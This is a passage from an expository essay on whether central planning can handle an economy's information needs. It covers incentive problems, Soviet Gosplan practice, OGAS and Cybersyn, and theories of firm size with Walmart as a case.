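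Profit is an imperfect guide in markets too. Cockshott and Cottrell return to Hayek's tin and point out that a canner who sees the price rise doesn't know whether miners are on strike or the ore is running out. Switching to another metal makes sense only if the ore is running out, so the canner needs to know the cause. Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi argued in 2017 that Hayek's market is best seen as an algorithm for processing information, and that the algorithm can fail. Because prices are informative, traders try to infer from them what others know. If the price of tin rises and some traders buy because they suspect that a mine has closed, the price rises again, and canners use less of a metal that is no scarcer than before. Discovery can also be harmful, as when a firm finds a cheaper process that poisons a river. Witt (2013), in a reappraisal of Hayek's argument, calls competition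 an "ambiguous" discovery procedure.

These replies weaken the claim that markets discover things reliably, but they don't provide a planner with a substitute for profit and loss. The substitutes that seem workable bring back much of the market.

### When honesty doesn't pay

People may also have good reason not to share what they could state. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026), a study of software companies, distinguishes this problem, which better incentives can address, from knowledge that remains local and hard to articulate even when everyone is willing to share it. Kirzner thought the problem of knowledge comes before that of motivation, according to a passage quoted by Econlib. Incentives can't make people reveal what they haven't noticed.

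Misreporting can spoil even the simplest plan. In Van Zandt's example of dividing a resource, four shops wanted 10, 30, 20 and 20 units, the centre had 60, and each shop got 5 less than its ideal. If the first shop asks for 17 instead of 10, the centre sees a shortfall of 27 and cuts each shop by 6.75. The first shop then gets 10.25, about what it wanted, and the others lose another 1.75 each. Each extra unit a shop asks for brings it three quarters of a unit when there are four shops, and almost a whole unit when there are a thousand, so under this rule the reward for exaggerating grows with the economy. If the centre charged a price instead, a shop that asked for too much would have to pay for it, and in a large economy its order would hardly affect the price, so it would gain little by exaggerating.

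Economists have also designed payments that let people earn the most by telling the truth. Suppose a ministry wants to know how much a steelworks can make. It asks the manager to promise a figure and pays £2 for each tonne promised. It adds £1 for each tonne made above the promise and deducts £3 for each tonne below it. The table shows the manager's bonus for different promises if the works can make 100 tonnes and does so.

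| Promise | Pay for the promise | Adjustment | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 tonnes | £160 | + £20 | £180 |
| 100 tonnes | £200 | 0 | £200 |
| 120 tonnes | £240 | − £60 | £180 |

The manager does best by promising exactly what the works can make. Soviet planners tried a bonus scheme of this kind in the 1970s.

The scheme works for a single year. If the ministry treats this year's output as next year's minimum and pays only for what exceeds it, a manager who reveals that the plant can make 100 tonnes earns a bonus once and then has to make 100 tonnes every year for nothing extra. The manager therefore gains by hiding some of the plant's capacity. The ministry could promise never to use what it learns, but it asked for the information in order to use it.

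Payments also affect only managers who care about them. If the ministry covers a factory's losses, the factory can bid any amount for a crane. *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge* treats a price as both a message about scarcity and a motive to act on it. On this reading, a planner's price provides the motive only if managers bear the cost. They may not have to own the factory, but they need some lasting stake in its results.

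Markets have a proven limit of their own. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary arrangement that pays for itself can guarantee a trade whenever both could gain. If the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100, even the best such arrangement completes a sale only when the value exceeds the cost by at least £25, which secures about 84 per cent of the possible gains. An outside authority could secure all of them by paying the seller the buyer's value and charging the buyer only the seller's cost, but it would lose about £17 a meeting on average and have to cover that from taxes. So misreporting gives planners a difficult design problem but is not, in theory, a reason to expect them always to do worse. The best-known solutions require letting managers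 keep some of the gains.

### If capacity were unlimited

Several recent writers argue that more capacity to collect and process data won't help. Phelan and Wenzel (2023), in *Big Data, Quantum Computing, and the Economic Calculation Debate*, conclude that removing every limit on the volume, velocity and variety of data would not let a more rational system replace the market, because the market process does more than collect scattered information. Phelan (2020), in *Can entrepreneurship be learned by intelligent machines*, had already asked whether machines could take over the entrepreneur's role. The Cosmos Institute also says that processing power and data collection were never the fundamental obstacle. It argues that people's expectations and wants change as they trade, so a planner who replaced trading would destroy the system it was trying to model.

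The growth claim is that R, the information a planner needs, exceeds C, the amount the centre can take in, once the economy is large enough. Phelan and Wenzel claim that the planner does worse than the market even if C is infinite. If the growth claim is right, planning should work in a small enough economy, and better equipment should extend it to larger ones. But if Phelan and Wenzel are right, better equipment should make little difference at any size.

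Small groups do plan successfully, which counts against the stronger view. Mises allowed for this by making an exception for the household. His followers can answer that a household still relies on an outside market, because it buys most things at market prices. But Mises's own reason was that the father can oversee everything from start to finish. He can watch his daughter mend a fence and see that she is good at it, and neither of them has to put her skill into words. He couldn't do this for a million people, so some tacit knowledge is a problem for planners because of the economy's size, and the growth claim applies to it.

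Martinelli (2024) argues in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that advances in AI have reopened the debate because neither Mises nor Hayek showed conclusively that planning is impossible in principle. For Martinelli, the decisive objection is that planning removes entrepreneurs, whom AI can't recreate. This objection is stronger for some industries than for others. A cement works makes a standard product by a known method for customers whose needs are fairly predictable, so a planner would need little discovery to run it. Whether planning could work there depends mostly on whether the figures can arrive and be used in time, and so on whether the growth claim is true. For a new consumer product, or a technology that would make cement obsolete, a larger C would bring the planner more reports about products that already exist. Phelan and Wenzel are probably right about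 such cases, and the growth claim doesn't matter to their argument. How much planning could achieve overall therefore depends on how much of an economy resembles the cement works. That share is likely to be smaller in a rich country, where more of what people buy is new.

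## What did planned economies do when they could not handle the information?

The Soviet Union ran most of its industry by central plan from the late 1920s until shortly before its collapse in 1991. Planners in Moscow set targets for a few thousand important goods, out of the 12 million products that Alec Nove counted. They left the details to ministries and factories, and kept changing the plan after the year had begun. Output grew quickly for decades, but factories and shops were usually short of something. This record is not a clean test of whether the knowledge an economy needs outgrows what a centre can take in, because the planners also had to work with reports that were often late, false or secret.

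### Material balances

Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, planned with material balances. A material balance is a two-sided account for a single good. For cement, one side lists the expected supply from production, stocks and imports, and the other lists how much will go to building sites, factories, exports and reserves. Gosplan had to make the two sides equal for every good it covered. Markevich and Gregory (2003), in *Soviet Planning Archives*, reconstruct the yearly timetable from government files of the 1930s:

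- In June and July, the leadership and Gosplan set a few "control figures" for the whole economy, mostly by projecting recent output forward.
- From September to December, Gosplan gave each ministry its own control figures, and the ministry divided them among its *glavki*, departments that each ran one branch of industry. Factories reported what they could make and what they needed, and the ministries bargained with Gosplan over both.
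- Around New Year, the government approved the ministries' plans.
- From January to March or later, factories received their "final" targets for a year that had already begun.

If the planned uses of steel exceeded the supply, Gosplan could raise the output target, cut a user's allocation, or look for stocks and imports. Raising the target meant that steelworks needed more coal, so the coal balance had to change too, and then the balances for everything the mines used. Kushnirsky, who worked for almost 14 years at a Gosplan research institute in Ukraine, describes in *Soviet Planning* how one correction could spread through many industries.

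He reports that Gosplan prepared about 400 balances for the 1981–85 five-year plan and more than 2,000 for the annual plan for 1981. In 1973 Gosplan balanced 1,943 items, covering 70 per cent of industrial production, according to the P2P Foundation's *Material Balance Planning*. With 2,000 balances, Gosplan had one for every 6,000 of the 12 million products.

The number of targets in the national plan rose and fell with politics. It rose from about 4,700 in 1940 to about 9,500 in 1953, the year Stalin died. His successors thought that Moscow was deciding too much, so they cut the number to about 6,300 in 1954 and went on cutting. Soviet factories didn't make a third fewer products in 1954, so the count reflected what the centre chose to look at more than the size of the economy. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev went further and handed most factories to about a hundred regional councils. Regional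 officials knew their own factories better than Moscow did, but they tended to supply those factories first, and in 1965 the government brought the industrial ministries back.

### Three goods and a few rounds

Manove and Weitzman (1978), in *Aggregation for Material Balances*, describe a standard model of this process. In each round, every producer works out what inputs its current target would need and orders them from its suppliers. Each supplier then adds up its orders, including those for final users such as households, and takes the total as its new target. In symbols, the new targets are

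Xₜ = AXₜ₋₁ + D,

where A is the input-output matrix and D lists the deliveries to final users.

Suppose an economy makes 100 units each of steel, coal and machinery. Making a unit of steel takes 0.5 units of coal and 0.2 of machinery. A unit of coal takes 0.2 of steel and 0.2 of machinery, and a unit of machinery takes 0.5 of steel and 0.2 of coal. That leaves 30 units of steel, 30 of coal and 60 of machinery for final users. The leadership now wants 99 units of machinery for final users instead of 60. The table starts from last year's output and shows the targets after each round. The last column adds up the shortages that would remain if the planners stopped after that round.

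| | Steel | Coal | Machinery | Total shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's output | 100 | 100 | 100 | 39 |
| After one round | 100 | 100 | 139 | 27 |
| After two rounds | 119.5 | 107.8 | 139 | 17 |
| After three rounds | 121.1 | 117.6 | 144.5 | 9 |
| Full balance | 130 | 125 | 150 | 0 |

In the first round only the machinery target changes, because the machine builders have not yet ordered more steel. They do so in the second round, and the steelworks order more coal in the third. If the planners stop after two rounds, coal is about 8 per cent short of what the plan requires.

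Real planners could start from a better guess. Manove and Weitzman ran the model on a 19-sector Soviet table for 1966, using random starting targets scaled to match demand in total. The imbalance fell to 22 per cent of its original size after one round and to 3.5 per cent after two. So a few complete rounds would have removed most of the imbalance, at least for broad sectors. But a balance for the whole metals sector can still hide a surplus of rails and a shortage of tinplate. Planning in full detail would have meant balancing at least hundreds of thousands of items, which Manove and Weitzman thought planners lacked the time and money to do.

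A modern computer could run 20 such rounds for 12 million goods in under a minute, according to the earlier estimate for Cockshott's method. Soviet planners had to run each round on paper through ministries, *glavki* and factories, in the autumn, when they were also bargaining.

### Cutting, grouping and copying last year

Planners could stop the chain of corrections by cutting somebody's allocation instead of raising output. After two rounds of the example, they could make the plan add up by cutting households' coal from 30 units to about 20 and trimming the final deliveries of steel and machinery. No factory's needs would change, so planners would not need another round. Kushnirsky says Gosplan planned for "satisfied" demand, which was usually less than users had asked for, and the ministries then had to fit their output to what they got.

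Some users had to go short under this method, so the planners needed an order of priority. The encyclopedia article *Material Balances* describes three priority classes of goods, high, medium and low, with the lowest planned away from the centre. This resembles the planner with limited capacity who gives more bits to steel than to buttons. Manove and Weitzman's figures give some support to favouring heavy industry. By their calculation, a rouble's worth of imbalance in metals matters about four and a half times as much as one in agriculture, because changes in metal output set off longer chains of orders.

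Planners also grouped goods. The government approved a balance for coal as a whole and for a few large coalfields, and Gosplan then divided it by grade. According to Kushnirsky, planners set production targets before they knew the detailed mix of products, so factories often received something other than what they needed. The factories used whatever was available, which raised costs and lowered quality.

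The simplest method was to take what a factory made last year and add a few per cent, which requires one figure per factory and no knowledge of how it works. Tony Cliff, a Trotskyist critic of the Soviet state, quotes a case from a Soviet newspaper of 1955. A brick plant had cut its baking time to 9.8 hours, against an industry average of 12.4, and its target for the next year was 9.7 hours. The plant then ran short of raw materials, missed the target and was listed as a failing enterprise, although it still got more out of its equipment than other plants did. The steelworks manager in the bonus example faced the same penalty for revealing capacity, and managers learned to avoid it by keeping some capacity hidden.

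### A plan that was never final

The French economist Eugène Zaleski compared Soviet plans with what happened and concluded that the economy was not really planned. Officials adopted a plan and then allocated resources case by case, a practice he called "resource management". Markevich and Gregory searched the archives partly to test his conclusion, and their evidence mostly supports it.

By 15 September 1938, the heavy industry ministry's main departments (*glavki*) had approved only 71.5 per cent of the plans for that year. Many large textile firms around Moscow had not seen an annual plan for years. As Markevich and Gregory point out, late approval doesn't prove that nobody was planning, since public universities also start the year without an approved budget. Factories worked from provisional agreements, though some refused to sign supply contracts until they had an approved plan.

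Managers complained more about changes than about delays. In 1933, after the vehicle plan for the first quarter was settled, the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, tripled Kazakhstan's allocation and sent 90 per cent of cars to the bodies that supervised farming. These two decisions wrecked the plan. In 1946 the minister for the aviation industry told a meeting that it was "better to have one plan than to change it twenty times". Stalin saw the changes as a strength, and wrote that any plan was only a first approximation.

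Correcting the plan took a lot of senior officials' time. In 1935 the Gorky region asked to cut its timber target from 25 to 23 million cubic metres, partly because it lacked horses. The chairman of Gosplan, the timber minister and the fuel commissioner met the region's representatives in Moscow, refused the cut and gave them 50 more tractors. Every plan brought thousands of such petitions. If 5,000 arrived in a quarter and each took five officials half a day, they would have occupied about 190 people full-time, more than a quarter of the roughly 700 specialists Gosplan employed in the mid-1930s. Most petitions never got such a hearing, and in those cases whether a factory got its coal depended partly on how hard its minister could bully people. Stalin wondered whether Gosplan could stand up to the pressure.

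### Shortage and hoarding

In a popular Soviet anecdote, retold in the P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning*, a factory with a target for the number of nails made tiny ones, and a factory with a target in tonnes made enormous ones. The story may be invented, but it illustrates a real problem. The plan could describe a product by only a few figures, and managers earned their bonuses by meeting those figures, whether or not anybody could use the goods.

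Managers also protected themselves against unreliable supplies by asking for more than they needed and building up stocks. The head of heavy industry was dismayed to learn that his factories had been meeting their output plans for years on 40 to 50 per cent of the supplies they had requested. A factory that needs 100 tonnes and expects to get half of what it asks for will ask for 200. Once every factory does this, the planner can learn very little from the requests about what factories need. The ministry's supply director admitted that he worked by trial and error, giving one *glavk* 100 units and another 90, then reversing the amounts the next quarter to see what happened.

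In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), the Hungarian economist János Kornai attributed shortages to the incentives of socialist firms. These firms had a "soft budget constraint", meaning that the state would cover their losses. A firm couldn't go bankrupt by buying too much, so it had almost no reason to limit its demand for materials, machines and workers. Each firm's hoarding made shortages worse for the others, which gave them more reason to hoard. On Kornai's account, a planner with perfect balance sheets would still have faced shortages, because firms would have wanted more steel however much they received.

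Inventory figures fit this explanation. In the early 1980s, Soviet manufacturers held about three roubles' worth of materials for every rouble's worth of finished goods, whereas American and British manufacturers held roughly equal amounts of each. Soviet firms had trouble buying supplies but almost none selling their products, so they kept their reserves as materials.

### Information that nobody had

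In *Economic Information in the Life and Death of the Soviet Command System*, Harrison (2002) argues that the Soviet economy ran on a small amount of poor information. Some information was never produced. The statistical archives appear to hold a price and quantity for every product the state ever made, but they describe even the most complex machines by no more than two or three characteristics. An American mail-order catalogue of the early twentieth century gave many times as much detail. Soviet producers had no reason to study their customers, who took whatever they could get.

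Officials also concealed information from each other. Between 1930 and 1941 the government and its main economic committee issued more than 32,000 decrees and published fewer than 4,000 of them. In 1948 the deputy interior minister objected to telling the finance ministry how many prisoners were in labour camps, although it needed the figure to budget for their upkeep. Arms factories refused to tell the defence ministry what weapons cost. They claimed that this was a military secret, but withholding it actually helped them bargain over the price. Harrison thinks this secrecy suited the leaders, because officials who knew little about decisions above them or in other ministries found it harder to lobby or make private deals.

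The information that did reach the centre was often wrong. Factories had reason to hide failures and spare capacity, and ministers often preferred not to hear about every setback. Leaders nevertheless relied on official growth rates that few other people believed. Harrison cites the Russian economist Grigorii Khanin, who argued that exaggerated figures made the leadership complacent in the 1970s and 1980s, when people queuing in shops could already see that things were getting worse.

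More capacity to send information to Moscow would not have helped much with any of this. But Harrison also says that the top of the hierarchy could handle very little information, partly because the technology was poor and partly because leaders preferred small staffs they could trust. Many officials had nothing more advanced than an abacus on their desks until the end of the Soviet period.

### OGAS

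Viktor Glushkov, head of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, held that planning information grows at least as fast as the square of output. In the early 1960s he began designing a national computer network, later known as OGAS, to carry it. His 1964 design had a main computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other large cities and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices, all joined by telephone lines. People would enter each figure once, where it arose, and any authorised user could then look it up. Glushkov also wanted the network to replace cash with electronic payments, but senior colleagues persuaded him to drop the idea. He expected the whole scheme to take three or four five-year plans and cost at least 20 billion roubles.

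The network would also have changed who controlled the figures. Vladimir Starovskii, who ran the Central Statistical Administration, had kept so much data secret that Anastas Mikoian, one of the country's leaders, complained publicly in 1956 about "comrade Starovskii's safes". By Glushkov's account, Starovskii opposed the network, saying that Lenin had founded his agency and it was coping perfectly well. Gosplan, the finance ministry and the statisticians each wanted to control any system that was built. On 1 October 1970 the Politburo considered the plan while Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Aleksei Kosygin, the prime minister, were both absent. Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, spoke against it, and the Politburo approved a reduced version in which ministries would develop their own computer systems. The ministries built thousands of systems, many of which could not exchange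 data with each other.

The historian Benjamin Peters attributes the failure mainly to this rivalry between agencies. He contrasts the Soviet project with the American network that grew into the internet, where researchers shared their work and the state paid. Poor telephone lines and a shortage of reliable computers also hindered the Soviet project.

Glushkov's network might not have been much use for planning even if the state had built it, because the figures it delivered faster would still have been padded. Kushnirsky describes an attempt in 1972–73 to get every ministry to supply the figures for an input-output table. The ministries' institutes simply divided the materials that the ministries were requesting by the production targets. The resulting "technological" coefficients therefore included whatever padding was in the requests, and everybody had to start again when a target changed.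 Gosplan regarded the project as largely a failure.

### Cybersyn

Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile tried a different design. In 1971 Fernando Flores, an official at the state development agency, asked the British consultant Stafford Beer to help manage the growing number of nationalised firms. Beer drew on Ashby's idea that a regulator needs as much variety as the disturbances it faces, and concluded that a centre should filter out most information and hear only about problems that the people below it could not solve.

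In Beer's system, Cybersyn, each factory was to send about ten indicators a day, such as output and absenteeism, by telex (a network of linked teleprinters) to a computer in Santiago. A program compared each figure with its normal range and checked for trends. If it found a problem, it alerted the factory first, which had a set time to fix it. If the factory failed, the next level of management received an exception report, and so on up to the ministry. With 300 factories, the computer would receive 3,000 figures a day. If one in fifty was abnormal and the factories solved two thirds of the problems themselves, 20 would go further up. This is a much lighter load than a set of material balances, but the system helps only with problems that show up in the chosen indicators, and it can't be used to decide what the country should produce.

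In October 1972 truck owners went on strike against the government and cut off supplies to much of the country. Officials used the telex network, which carried about 2,000 messages a day, to find out which factories were short of materials, where there was fuel, and which trucks were still running. The government kept essential supplies moving, but the strike ended only in November, after Allende had brought military officers into his cabinet. People coordinated the supplies mostly by reading and answering telexes, and the exception reports played little part. The strike is therefore better evidence for the value of a fast channel and a short list of urgent goods than for the value of Beer's software.

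The historian Eden Medina found that by May 1973 the system included, to some degree, about a quarter of the nationalised firms, which earned over half of that sector's revenue. Beer's operations room never got beyond a prototype. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project after less than two years, so nobody knows whether it would have worked in normal times, or whether managers would have started reporting normal-looking figures to keep the ministry from intervening.

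### How much was volume to blame?

The volume of information explains some of what Soviet planners did. They grouped goods, drew up no balance for most of them and stopped after a few rounds because full detail was beyond them. But if the growth of information with the size of the economy explained the rest, smaller economies should have had much less trouble, and the record fits this poorly. The late plans, padded requests and constant interventions in Markevich and Gregory's files date from the 1930s, when Soviet industry was a fraction of its later size. Kornai developed his theory of shortage from Hungary, a country of about ten million people. Hungary isn't a perfect test, because a small country may make nearly as many kinds of product as a large one, but if size were the main cause, Hungary should have had noticeably less trouble than the Soviet Union.

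Some of the difficulty came from political choices. Markevich and Gregory found no permanent procedure for drawing up a plan. Each year brought new instructions, and ministries spent time arguing over deadlines before they could argue over steel. Clear rules would have reduced the work, but would also have made it harder for superiors to intervene at will. The centre was also small by choice. Gosplan had about 700 specialists for the whole country, while each industrial ministry had between 1,000 and 8,000.

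Decades of growth rule out the strongest version of the argument against planning. Soviet real income per head rose about fivefold between the 1920s and the 1980s, according to figures Harrison considers the best available, although consumption rose by less. Artemov and Vodichev (2024), in *Economic Strategies in the "Khrushchev Decade"*, note that the Soviet economy grew faster than the American and British ones during that decade. Harrison attributes the growth to standardised goods, which require little information. A planner who wants more cement and electricity needs few details about the people who will use them.

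Soviet growth slowed sharply in the mid-1970s. Around then, computing and communication were becoming much cheaper in the West, and consumers there were moving towards services and products made to their own specifications. Growth would have slowed if the Soviet system couldn't supply the extra information that such goods and services need. This version of the claim that an economy's information needs outgrow the centre measures the economy's size by the variety of what people want, and it fits the record best. Harrison himself calls the explanation speculation. Economists already have more explanations for the slowdown than they can tell apart with the data, and nobody has measured how much information the Soviet economy had or used.

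The volume of information and poor incentives also made each other worse. In December 1937 the head of heavy industry's supply department complained that his staff couldn't properly check the orders they received. If officials can check only one order in a hundred, a factory that doubles its request will probably get away with it, and an honest factory will go short. The defence ministry, though, stationed its own people in the arms factories and could refuse the factories' output. Harrison says it was the only customer with the power to make producers adapt their goods to its needs. Putting five inspectors in each of the country's 50,000 industrial establishments would have taken 250,000 people. The Soviet Union could have spared them, but they would have needed a reason to care about people buying shoes as much as the defence ministry cared about its tanks.

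## Why do large firms plan internally, and what limits their size?

Market economies contain a lot of planning too. Inside a company, managers tell people what to do, and departments usually supply each other without agreeing a price. Walmart, the American retailer, runs its stores, warehouses and lorries this way with about two million employees, and some socialists treat it as evidence that planning could work for a whole economy. But when planning gets too expensive, a company can stop growing and buy from outsiders instead. Large firms are therefore much better evidence of how planning costs grow for the tasks they keep than for the tasks they leave to the market.

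### The cost of using prices

The British economist Ronald Coase, in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), asked why firms plan. A worker who moves to another department usually does so because a manager said to, not because wages there have risen. If prices could coordinate everything at no cost, nobody would need such instructions.

Ronald Coase argued that firms plan internally because using prices has a cost. Somebody has to find out what the prices are and negotiate a contract for every exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This is most useful when the employer can't say in advance what the work will be. A builder who needs an electrician on 200 days a year, but never knows which days or for what, would otherwise have to negotiate 200 separate contracts.

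Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. He thought that managing an extra transaction costs more as the firm grows, and that managers of larger firms make more mistakes about where to use people and materials. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction costs it as much as buying the same thing on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it.

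Suppose each market transaction costs £50 in searching and haggling, while organising one inside the firm costs £10, plus £1 for every 100 transactions the firm already handles. The firm stops growing at 4,000 transactions, where the next one would cost £50 either way. If the telephone halves the cost of organising, the firm grows to 9,000. If it halves only the cost of using the market, the firm shrinks to 1,500, and if it halves both, the firm stays at 4,000. Coase made this point about the telephone in a footnote. A firm's growth therefore doesn't by itself show that planning has become cheaper, because markets may have become more expensive to use.

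He also expected the cost of organising to rise when transactions are spread over a wider area, when they differ more from each other, and when prices are more likely to change. A firm that opens a hundred identical bakeries should therefore find planning easier than one that opens a bakery, a shipyard and a hospital.

In the debate about socialism, the economist Evan Durbin had argued that business managers already solve the problems that supposedly defeat a planner. Coase saw some merit in this, but pointed out that a state imposes its plan on industry, whereas firms arise voluntarily because they are a more efficient way to organise production. Competition among firms therefore leads to an "optimum" amount of planning.

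### An owl that became a cat

In 1967 the American economist Oliver Williamson built a model that used copying experiments to explain what limits the size of firms. In one such experiment, by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's drawing, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) sets out and extends Williamson's model.

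Williamson assumed that a subordinate carries out only a fraction a of what a superior intends. If that fraction is the same at every level of the hierarchy and nobody corrects the loss, a fraction aᵏ of the top manager's intentions is carried out k levels down. If a is 90 per cent, 81 per cent is carried out two levels down and 66 per cent four levels down.

The table shows how this limits a firm's size, assuming that each manager has ten subordinates and earns one and a half times as much as each of them. A worker earns £100 a day and would produce goods worth £200 a day, after the cost of materials, if instructions arrived perfectly. Managers' pay raises the wage cost to about £118 per worker, whatever the size of the firm.

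| Steps from top to bottom | Workers | Share of intentions that arrives | Value produced per worker | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | £180 | £620 |
| 2 | 100 | 81% | £162 | £4,400 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73% | £146 | £28,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 66% | £131 | £136,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59% | £118 | £45,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 53% | £106 | Loss of £11.4 million |

The firm does best with 10,000 workers. Without the loss of control, its size would have no limit, since managers' pay per worker is the same at every size. The loss builds up slowly, because a firm with ten times as many workers still produces nine times as much. The best size is very sensitive to a. If a is 92 per cent, the best size is a million workers, and if a is 95 per cent, it is ten billion, more than the population of the world. Williamson's model therefore gives a good reason to expect a limit but is little help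 in estimating it.

The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller objected in 1980 that monitoring could correct the errors, letting a firm grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that a copy can't be more faithful than the original. But a copy can be more faithful than the one before it if somebody checks it against the original, and a company can send the same written order to everybody. A till's record of a sale reaches head office unchanged, however many ranks of managers there are. Williamson's multiplication applies better to aims and judgements, which people reinterpret as they pass them on, than to figures.

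Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further and argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even if nothing around it changes. They simulated a manager and a subordinate who exchange slightly garbled requests and reports. In eight of ten runs, control collapsed suddenly within a hundred rounds. The collapse depends on the assumption that poor requests produce disproportionately poor answers. In their earlier version, where the quality of answers fell only in proportion to that of requests, control varied but never collapsed.

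### Sending up only the hard problems

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano offered a more favourable picture of hierarchy. In his model, workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who pass the hardest ones further up. Managers mainly answer questions, so the people at the top don't need to know most of what happens below.

Suppose each worker meets ten problems a day, solves eight and passes the other two to a manager. A manager who spends 15 minutes on each problem can deal with 32 a day, enough for 16 workers. If managers also solve 80 per cent of the problems that reach them and pass up the rest, a senior manager can serve five managers. A firm with 2,000 workers then needs four levels of management, and one with 1.25 million needs eight. Both firms need about one manager for every 13 workers, and in both, 32 problems a day reach the top manager.

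The load on the centre therefore doesn't grow, and the total cost of management grows in proportion to the firm. Stafford Beer's Cybersyn relied on the same filtering in Chile. Filtering works as long as somebody can solve each problem separately. If a port strike leaves every shop short of the same goods, each manager can see only part of the problem, and somebody above them has to decide which shops go without.

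Garicano's theory also implies that information and communication technologies should have opposite effects on where decisions are made. If a database helps workers find answers, they refer fewer questions to their managers. If it becomes easier to ask a manager, it makes sense to refer more decisions upwards. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues tested this in *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, using data on firms in the United States and seven European countries. Plant managers had more autonomy and supervised more people where they had software that combines a company's records of stocks, orders and costs. Production workers with computer-aided design and manufacturing tools also had more autonomy. Both groups had less autonomy where firms had data networks. The results held when Bloom and colleagues used differences in telecommunication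 costs that arose from countries' regulations to test whether the networks were a cause. So cheaper computing doesn't necessarily favour central control, even when it makes a centre more capable.

### What managers keep to themselves

Williamson's model doesn't depend on dishonesty, and Garicano's assumes that people pass problems up willingly. *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (McAfee and McMillan, 1995) models firms in which each member knows something about the firm's capabilities that others don't. It finds that production is inefficient even though everybody behaves rationally, and that the inefficiency grows with the number of ranks between the person who has the information and the person who decides.

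Suppose each manager in a chain of five can safely add 5 per cent to the budget request from below. By the time the request reaches the top, it is 28 per cent too high. A rival with two levels would pad its request by 10 per cent and could charge less. McAfee and McMillan conclude that a firm with a long hierarchy may not survive in a competitive industry, because it needs some surplus to cover what its members keep.

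Competition can therefore limit a firm's size before the volume of information does. Soviet ministries also had problems with padded requests, but no rival could undercut them.

### Cookies and satellites

Canbäck (1997), in *Managerial Diseconomies of Scale*, found only about 60 works that dealt with the disadvantages of size in any depth. These suggested that size slows a firm's growth more than it reduces its profits. He observed that no American business had more than a million employees or ten levels of hierarchy. Walmart, the largest, had 910,000 employees in 1998. It later reached 2.1 million, according to The Nation's *Operation Rollback*, so a million employees was not a fixed limit.

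Some firms have grown by moving decisions to the centre. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, had a computer system that forecast customer numbers and told each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to give away samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote its co-founder, Debbi Fields: "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." From 1987, Walmart linked its stores by satellite to its headquarters in Arkansas, which let managers there see each item's sales as they happened. In 1991 it introduced Retail Link, which generated orders for each store and let suppliers see the same sales data. Managers at headquarters decided what each store would stock.

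Hayek's knowledge of time and place included knowledge of spare stock, which Walmart's headquarters could know better than a local shopkeeper. But the company's system records what customers buy from the goods on offer. It doesn't record what they looked for and couldn't find, unless an employee notices and reports it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that, over the same decades, the share of American retail sales and employment accounted for by businesses with a single shop fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Across the private sector, the average share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest more in information technology have grown larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

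These figures fit the idea that technology makes central planning easier, but they don't measure planning. Much of the rise in national retail concentration came from chains that expanded into new areas, and a chain can also grow through mergers, cheaper imports or stronger bargaining with suppliers. A large firm may also let its branches make many decisions. Bloom and colleagues' results are better evidence because they measure who makes decisions.

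Asriyan and Kohlhas (2025), in *The Macroeconomics of Data*, examined the forecasts that managers of listed American firms published between 2002 and 2022. The managers' forecasts of the next year's revenue became 24 to 41 per cent more accurate over that period, depending on the measure. Larger firms forecast better than smaller ones, even when forecasting the national economy, which they don't control. This counts against the view that large organisations always know less. But a firm can predict its total sales well without knowing which shop will run out of milk.

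### The People's Republic of Walmart

Two socialist writers, Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski, based their 2019 book *The People's Republic of Walmart* on such cases. An excerpt, Phillips and Rozworski (2019), *We're Not Defending Walmart, We're Just Intrigued*, ends its argument with "We plan. And it works." They dislike how Walmart treats its workers, but argue that its methods could serve an economy under democratic control. According to a review in The Baffler, they count about 69 companies among the world's hundred largest economies. They also compare Walmart with Switzerland, in a passage Econlib quotes.

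Comparing Walmart's revenue with a country's output exaggerates the firm's size, because a country's output counts only the value added there, while a shop's revenue includes what it paid for its goods. Walmart's revenue was about $510 billion in the year to January 2019, but it spent roughly three quarters of that on the goods it sold, so it added at most about $130 billion of value. This is still more than many countries produce, so Phillips and Rozworski are right that planning can work on a very large scale.

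A large firm's planning task may not be similar to a central planner's. The headquarters of a chain with 10,000 shops that each stock 100,000 items (roughly Walmart's size) needs a billion stock figures. But a shop's next order depends mostly on its own sales and the nearest warehouse's stock. If the chain doubles its number of shops, it has twice as many figures and orders to handle, but each order is no harder to work out than before.

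Kónya (2020), in *Planned Economy and Economic Planning*, a reply from the Austrian school, describes firms like Walmart as having "huge scale, little depth". Walmart connects producers with shoppers, but it doesn't decide how much steel should go into tractors and how much into frying pans. Mises thought distributing finished goods was the part of a planner's job that a socialist state could manage.

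Walmart also has a single goal and, like Hayek's canning firm, uses prices that other people's trading produces. Phillips and Rozworski concede that prices still go into corporate plans. The Canadian socialist Sam Gindin complains that they never explain how planners would compare unlike goods without prices. This is a strong objection to a plan without prices, but a weaker one to Lange's board, which would publish its own.

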